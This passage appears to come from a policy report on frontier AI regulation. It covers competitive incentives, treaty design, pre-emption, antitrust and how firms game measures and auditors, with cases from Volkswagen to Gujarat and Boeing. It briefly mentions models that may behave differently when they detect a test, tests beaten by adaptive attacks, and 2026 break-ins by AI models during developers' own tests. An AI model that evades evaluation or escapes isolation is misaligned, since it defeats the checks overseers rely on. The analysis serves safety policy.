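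Because revenue is a poor test of who can cause a catastrophe, a drafter could use computing or spending to decide who must take precautions. The drafter could then use revenue only to decide how much reporting to require, since it is a reasonable test of who can afford the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It would also count the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not escape the rules by splitting itself up.

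### Rivals outside the rule

Suppose that, in the two-developer example, a law forbids A to rush but does not apply to B, perhaps because B is abroad.

| Whom the rule binds | A earns | B earns | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Only A | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A would pay up to 20 to defeat a rule that bound it alone, and up to 10 to get a rule that bound both. So a company that fights one safety bill and supports another may be consistent, and its opposition to a one-sided rule doesn't show that the precautions it requires are unreasonable.

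The one-sided rule still halves the harm to outsiders, which is a good reason not to wait for a rule that binds every developer. But this result assumes that B is no more dangerous with 80 of the market than with 50. If a rushing developer's expected harm is proportional to its sales, B alone would cause 160 in harm to outsiders, and the rule would prevent only a fifth of the total.

A government that cannot bind B may still control who sells in its own country. Suppose it bars any developer that rushes, and that B, by rushing, would otherwise win 80 per cent of sales in every country. Suppose also that this country makes up a quarter of the world market. If B rushes, it can sell only in the other three-quarters, where it takes in 60. After expected accident costs of 10, it earns 50, the same as it would earn by being careful. If the country's share of the market is any larger, B earns more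 by complying.

In practice B might also evade the rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game between governments and companies, in which a company can comply, evade or leave the market. If it evades, the government must either enforce the rule more strictly or tolerate the breach. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Companies sometimes adopt one market's rule everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required a common charging socket. This is more likely when making two versions costs more than complying.

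### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

Governments faced a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and American producers feared further limits that would not apply to their foreign competitors. In 1986 their trade association and DuPont, the largest producer, announced their support for international limits. Like A in the example, they wanted any limits to bind their competitors too.

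The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required rich members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not risk being bound almost alone. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later bans covered exports to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

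The economist Scott Barrett (2003) argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that these trade limits changed countries' incentives. A country outside the treaty could otherwise have won the customers that members gave up, but under the limits each new member closed another market to outsiders. Once enough countries had joined, even one that cared nothing about ozone could be better off joining.

Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. Members have tightened it several times and phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), from the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies, projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

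The trade limits were not the only thing that helped. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs of complying, and China and India joined only after members had agreed to set it up. Producers could also sell substitutes. Even without the trade limits, the United States had little reason to hold out. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) cites a government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country made cuts.

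An AI treaty would have some of the same advantages, since few companies can train frontier models and few make the chips. But a ban on foreign models would be harder to enforce than a ban on refrigerators containing CFCs, because people can use a model over the internet without anything passing through customs. Countries gave up little by refusing CFCs once there were substitutes, but they could give up much more by refusing the most capable foreign model, which makes the threat less believable. Cheating on an AI treaty might also be harder to detect. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again after 2012, scientists noticed it in air samples and traced much of the increase to eastern China. A forbidden training run wouldn't leave a similar trace in the air, although the data centre it needs is hard to hide.

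### State laws and pre-emption

A state law that applies to every developer selling in the state treats competitors alike, so developers worry less about being bound alone than they do under a national rule that does not bind a foreign rival. The industry complains mainly about having to follow many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. He argues that such differences are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

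The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The cost argument is stronger for broad laws that reach thousands of businesses than for laws like SB 53, because the few companies that SB 53 binds most heavily can afford lawyers to review several statutes.

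Republicans began trying to displace state AI laws before Congress had a replacement ready. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing them (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

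The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

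States can weaken or abandon AI rules without losing in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

In the two-developer example, a federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would put both developers back in the first row of the table, where both rush. A strong national rule would put both in the last row, even if one sold only in states with no law of their own. So the effect of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws and whether states can add to it.

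In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the bill's federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the pre-emption. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and let Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

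The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is closer to Fiefia's division. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. But if Congress set the federal requirements in those three areas too low, states could not require more.

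On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would protect the public better if Congress sets its requirements too low, but companies might still face several different laws. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are weaker. For example, a 72-hour federal deadline for reporting every incident would be stricter than California's usual deadline but laxer than its deadline for the most urgent cases.

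According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), at the start of December Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but their 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto bills that pass. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The state laws remain in force for now.

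### Downloadable and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act would cover any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in principle includes a Chinese developer that sells to Americans. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but collecting them from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

Closing the market works even less well when a developer gives its model away. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them and remove safeguards. A government could forbid cloud companies to host models from developers that ignore its rules, and forbid businesses to build on them. These bans would reduce the developer's commercial reward, but they would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights, and criminals are more likely than law-abiding businesses to harm outsiders. A rule for downloadable models therefore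 has to apply before release, and a government can enforce such a rule only against developers within its reach.

The United States also tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting their supply of chips. A bill that supporters want to attach to the yearly defence act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The restrictions so far have had gaps. Lau and colleagues report that as of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Unlike Montreal's trade limits, which a country could escape by meeting the treaty's standards, a permanent ban would give China no reason to adopt safety rules, because adopting them would not end the ban.

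In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, neither of which binds developers, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is harder to sustain if rivals learn of each other's actions late, and the channel could still help with that. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to keep control of strategic matters such as computing and data, and to cooperate only where they gain economically. An agreement on preventing accidents might be easier to reach than one on who may build the most capable models.

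### Slowing down together

Developers could also try to bind each other. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If Meta stayed out, the others would be in the same position as A when the rule binds only A.

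American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily be one. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that competing on price would lead to bad work and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

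The suspicion behind the law is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices under an agreement they presented as cooperative research. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In the two-developer example, an agreement to be careful raises each company's profit from 40 to 50, entirely by avoiding accidents. A real agreement to slow down might also let companies sell old models for longer at higher prices, and an official would struggle to tell how much of the extra profit came from each source.

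Companies can reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on narrow safety measures, such as how to isolate agents during tests, and by not discussing prices or release dates. But Amodei's proposal concerns pace, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Congress could exempt an agreement that a public authority had approved and supervised. It could also set the limits itself. The companies would then need no agreement, and Meta would have to comply too. Competitors can generally lobby together for such a rule, even when they could not lawfully agree to the same limits in private.

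## Deciding what the rule measures

Nobody can directly observe how safe an AI developer is, so officials have to enforce rules using a substitute, such as a test score, a report or the amount of computing used to train a model. Once a penalty depends on the substitute, developers have a reason to do well on it whether or not they become safer.

### Why firms neglect what nobody measures

Around 1990 Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina had already given her classes the answers to questions on the state's tests to improve her own rating. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the dispute to introduce a general model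 of jobs that involve several tasks.

In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it and, if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, less of the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract may therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus. This happens when the unmeasured task is essential, the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, and the worker will do a fair amount without a bonus. Under these conditions, a fixed wage is best however accurately the employer can measure the other task.

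Suppose an AI developer has ten safety staff. Some work on dangers a mandatory test covers, and the rest work on dangers it leaves out. In each group, the first person prevents 10 units of harm, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth.

| Staff on tested dangers | Staff on other dangers | Tested harm prevented | Other harm prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
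| 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 40 | 95 |

If the developer moves everyone to the tested dangers, its test results improve from 40 to 55, while the total harm it prevents falls from 80 to 55. If it hires five more people for the test and keeps everyone else on their current work, the total rises to 95. So whether the test helps depends on how much other work it displaces.

For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes down to

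*v*₁ − *sv*₂

where *v*₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, *v*₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and *s* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If *v*₁ is 10, *v*₂ is 15 and *s* is one half, the best bonus is 2.5, not 10. If *s* is two-thirds, the best bonus is zero. If the worker dislikes risk, an inaccurate measure brings the bonus closer to zero still.

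A government can't just copy the fixed wage, because customers also pay the developer, and they pay for capability. A developer that gets nothing for safety work will therefore put its effort into capability rather than spread it across the dangers. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies fit AI better. An employer can restrict the competing activity, as a rule does when it reduces the gain from rushing. An employer can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, and a rule could similarly require a developer to keep a separate team, with its own budget, for dangers that no test covers.

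### Methods, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide standards into three kinds. A standard can prescribe a method, require a result, or require a firm to plan and manage its own precautions. A food regulator could use any of the three in a meat plant.

| Kind of standard | In a meat plant | When it works best | How firms get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
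| Prescribed method | Install a certain chiller | Firms are alike and their technology changes slowly | Install the equipment and neglect it |
| Required result | Keep bacteria below a limit | Officials can measure the result cheaply | Do well only when officials are measuring |
| Required management process | Find out where contamination could occur and control it | Firms differ or change quickly, and results are hard to measure | Write a good plan and ignore it |

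American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to work out what could go wrong at each stage of processing. For each point where a plant can control a hazard, it must set a limit, check regularly that it is within the limit, and keep records. It must also say what it will do if it exceeds the limit, and must keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

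Massachusetts chose a weaker version for toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must draw up a plan to use less, and a state-approved planner must certify it. But they don't have to carry out the plan, and the public can't see it. Coglianese and Lazer think even this can help, because a firm that has to look for savings may find some that pay for themselves. But a planning requirement won't make a firm take a precaution that costs more than it saves.

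Frontier AI mostly belongs in the last row of the table. Developers use similar methods, but these change too quickly for a detailed list of techniques to stay useful, and regulators can't judge developers by counting catastrophes that haven't happened. Some precautions are settled enough to prescribe, though. For example, a law could require developers to cut test agents off from the internet without specifying how to train a model.

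### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. Regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, helped to expose this unintentionally. To advise European governments, it hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads. In 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on motorways, through cities and up a mountain. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

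Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In the laboratory, each Volkswagen emitted about half the limit or less. The third car, from another maker, met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural roads.

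The road tests gave regulators a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain, although they could not show what caused it or, with only three cars, how common it was. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had one, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The earliest were from the 2009 model year, so the official test had missed the fraud for about six years.

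American regulators had seen something similar before. Coglianese and Nash recall in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines in 1998. Those engines had also passed a laboratory test. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix after some time on the road to make the engines more responsive.

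Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test emissions on real roads. Because these tests can happen on any road, they are harder for a car's software to recognise. Even so, diesels certified to strict standards still sometimes emit two to four times the limit, according to the ICCT.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Firms can also defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that get easier as cars get heavier, because a heavy car needs more fuel. The targets fall in steps, so a carmaker can qualify for an easier target by adding a little weight to a car just below a threshold.

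Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that unusually many models weighed just enough to qualify for an easier fuel-economy target. They estimate that makers had added weight to 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles, by an average of 110 kilograms each. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the policy was meant to reduce, and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the loss at $1 billion a year, based on extra deaths in accidents.

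Heavier cars had easier targets for a reason: bringing a large car up to the same standard as a small one may cost far more for each litre saved. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets did better than a single target for every car. A single target did better still when makers who beat it could sell their surplus to those who missed it.

An AI rule has the same weakness if its strictness depends on something a developer can easily change. If the law requires thorough testing only before a public release, a developer can save money by using a model internally for longer. Internal use can be risky too, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. If the law is looser for single-purpose models, developers will describe more of their models that way. For each exemption, a drafter should ask what a developer would have to do to qualify and whether that would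 make anyone safer.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that required builders to meet goals, such as keeping out water, but let them choose how. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency.

Many of them began building in a Mediterranean style, with flat roofs, small eaves and smooth cladding with no gap behind it for water to drain away. After a separate change in 1995, they could also use untreated timber for the frames. In New Zealand's wet climate, the cladding leaked and the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives estimates of between 22,000 and 89,000 affected homes, and a widely used cost estimate of NZ$11.3 billion.

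The goal of keeping out water was sensible, but nobody could tell when a house was finished whether it would still be dry in ten years. Officials had to judge from drawings and inspections, and they did this badly. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes councils that approved inadequate documents and certified buildings without completing the inspections. Councils also worked separately and had only weak ways of sharing what they learned, according to *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*. A builder who saw a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the design.

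The political scientist Peter May examined the affair in a 2003 article, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*. The code set goals, but the system did too little to hold anyone accountable for meeting them. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), May also found accountability gaps in food safety and nuclear power, so requiring firms to manage their own risks does not remove the problem.

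It is less certain that New Zealand would have been better off with the old rules. Zuccollo and Hensen report Layton's estimate that a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year would have made up for the leaks. They don't show that the gain occurred, and any gain would not have gone to the people whose houses rotted. In 2004 the government replaced the system with a more prescriptive one. Zuccollo and Hensen conclude that even a rule that benefits the country as a whole will not last if it cannot avoid or handle large losses that fall on a few people.

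### What regulators could measure in AI

An AI regulator has five main things to measure, and a developer can do well on each of them without being safe.

| Measure | How well it tracks harm | How to meet it without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Poorly, because it is a rough guide to capability and no guide to care | Train with less computing and use more when the model runs |
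| Test scores | Fairly well for common faults, poorly for rare ones | Train the model for the test |
| Incident reports | Closely, but usually after the harm | Look for fewer incidents |
| Published frameworks | Only as well as the promises in them | Promise little |
| Safety cases | Potentially best, if the evidence is good | Leave out unfavourable evidence |

The amount of computing a developer uses is hard to fake because it requires chips and electricity, so it is useful for deciding whom a rule covers. But it can't show whether a developer has complied, because a careful developer and a reckless one may use the same amount.

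### The reliability of safety tests

Test scores come closer to what the public cares about. Suppose a law requires both developers in the two-developer example to pass a safety test before they sell anything, and a careful developer passes at no extra cost. If a developer that rushes can spend 5 to train its model to pass, it still gains 15 by rushing, and outsiders are in as much danger as before. The test deters rushing only if passing without being careful costs more than 20. A bigger penalty for failing makes no difference, because the developer doesn't fail.

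Recent research suggests that many tests are easy to pass in this sense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences against attempts to make a model misbehave. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The original tests had measured resistance to fixed attacks, whereas real attackers change their methods.

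A good score on a safety test may also reflect general capability or luck. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose along with general capability. A developer could report progress on such a test just by releasing a more capable model, even one that could do more damage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare results. Without such methods, a regulator can't tell whether a difference between two models' scores is real or due to chance.

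Even an honest test can miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten. If the model then carries out a million tasks a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and those tasks have to resemble what users ask for. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

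A regulator can make tests harder to beat by keeping the questions secret, replacing them often and paying people to find new attacks. It also needs an equivalent of the road test, such as regularly checking a sample of a model's real work after release to see whether the earlier test results predicted its behaviour. Customers' privacy limits how much of that work an inspector could read, but developers could remove names or let inspectors run agreed searches without taking copies. These checks can't replace testing before release for dangers that could do enormous harm the first time they occur.

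### Counting incidents

Incident reports record things that went wrong, so they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. But the number of reports depends on how hard a developer looks. If one developer has 10 incidents and notices 8, and another has 20 and notices 4, the more dangerous developer files half as many reports. A count of public reports at the end of June 2026 would have missed the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which went back to April.

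A rule that penalised developers for the number of incidents they reported would therefore reward them for not looking. A drafter can instead penalise late or missing reports. American aviation goes further. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could offer similar protection for near misses, while leaving developers liable for any harm they cause. One body should receive all the reports, to avoid what happened in New Zealand, where each council saw only part of a national problem.

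### Frameworks and safety cases

A published safety framework is the kind of management plan that the meat rules require, and inspectors can check whether a developer follows it. But a law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones, such as "We will apply appropriate safeguards," which are almost impossible to break. The meat rules partly solve this by making each plant set limits and say in advance what it will do if it exceeds them. An AI law could require developers to specify in their frameworks which test results would stop a release or a training run, and let the regulator reject limits that are too loose.

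A safety case requires more of the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms the argument could take for AI. A developer might argue that its model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, or that its controls would stop the model if it tried. Each claim needs different evidence. Tests of a model's abilities might support a claim that it can't design a weapon, but they wouldn't show whether the controls work.

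This makes a safety case harder to satisfy with a single good score, but the developer still chooses the evidence and knows which conclusion it needs. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that an aircraft that had flown for more than thirty years was safe.

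No frontier model has a record nearly that long, so an AI safety case would rest more heavily on argument and on tests that may be unreliable. A drafter can require the developer to include unfavourable results and to state what evidence would prove the argument wrong. The regulator also needs the power to reject a weak case, and reviewers with enough expertise and independence to recognise one. If an incident later contradicts the argument, the developer should have to stop relying on it until the developer has explained the error.

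## Deciding who checks and who pays the checker

A reviewer who can recognise a weak safety case is of little use if he would lose his next contract for saying so. In most industries with private audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the following year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a government changes those arrangements.

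### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants that could pollute heavily. A private firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the plant and to the state pollution board. The plant hired and paid the firm. The rules included safeguards that seem strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

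Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent. The auditors had placed nearly three-quarters of the plants just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without attracting attention.

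The experiment covered 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the usual system, and the rest came under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- The engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
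- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed far more plants just under the limit than the engineers did.

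The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Those plants had the most to fear, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits would have changed little if the board had routinely filed the reports and done nothing.

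Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also give reasons to think the changes depended on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no repeat checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, and repeat checks have to outweigh that incentive. Random assignment won't produce honest readings if the fee is too low to pay for taking them. Reports improved further when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, but this comparison was not randomized.

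The two-developer example shows how strong repeat checks need to be. Suppose an honest audit forces a developer to be careful, so that it loses the 20 it gains by rushing. It would then pay the auditor up to 20 for a false report, perhaps through future business. Suppose also that officials recheck one report in five, and that when they find a false one, the developer has to stop rushing and the auditor loses its licence. The false report is then worth only 16 to the developer, because it works four times in five. An auditor whose licence is worth 50 expects to lose 10 by lying, so the two can still agree on any price between 10 and 16. The licence would have to be worth more than 80 to rule out a deal. If officials recheck half the reports, it only has to be worth more than 20.

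This matters for AI because frontier developers are far larger than the organisations that evaluate them. A month's delay may cost a developer more than its evaluator's whole business is worth. AI rules based on Gujarat's one-in-five checks and modest bonuses would probably need more frequent checks, or a penalty for the developer as well.

Two other features of the Gujarat audits would be hard to copy. More than 30 audit firms took part each year, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A second engineer can also repeat a reading at the same chimney, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would work best on the parts of an AI audit that another team can reproduce, such as rerunning a sample of the tests on the same version of the model or trying to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated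 system.

### Who pays for credit ratings

For more than a century, credit rating agencies have graded how likely borrowers are to repay bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

The four-year gap allows a comparison because both agencies often rated the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when S&P still charged investors. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's. They rose only for bonds on which S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or the bond was of lower quality.

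Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. On this view, ratings rose because they contained more information. Both findings can be true, since an issuer that pays for a rating may show the agency more of its financial records and also expect a more lenient rating.

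Having investors pay for ratings does not remove the conflict of interest either, because investors who already own a bond want it to keep a good rating. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investor-paid ratings were likely to be biased towards what the clients wanted, although the bias was smaller when a company's investors were more sophisticated. An AI evaluator paid by a developer's corporate customers could have a similar conflict if those customers had already built their products on the model.

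The agencies failed worst on securities made from bundles of home loans. A few banks created most of these securities and paid the agencies large, steady fees, so an agency that was too strict could lose a lot of business at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis, reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Former employees told the commission that the agency had become more concerned with revenue and market share after it listed on the stock exchange in 2000. The commission also found faults that had less to do with fees, including models that took too little account of a possible nationwide fall in house prices.

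The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends payment by issuers, points out that even in the mortgage market, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. But ratings can put securities in the right order and still be badly wrong about how risky each one is. The correct order was little help to a pension fund that bought a top-rated security and wanted to know whether it was safe.

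Government rules had made the problem worse. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds could buy nothing else, so a good rating was valuable even to a buyer who didn't believe it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that this regulatory reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the choice of who paid for them. The argument is theoretical, but AI regulation could create the same incentive. If a law rewards developers for passing a private audit, for instance with protection from lawsuits, they will want to pass whether or not the audit is informative.

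In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency gave such securities their first rating, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. Congress then replaced the proposal with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, never set up the board. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

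### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Rating agencies and pollution auditors are at least separate from the companies they check, but in American aviation the checker can be the company's own employee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' engineers do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint those engineers individually, and they dealt directly with the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company ran its own certification unit and selected and managed its members. The unit had about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of about 45.

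In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new, more efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and call the result the 737 MAX. The new engines sat higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, because that would save airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

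MCAS at first operated only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the tail surface that controls the nose. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the extension and agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

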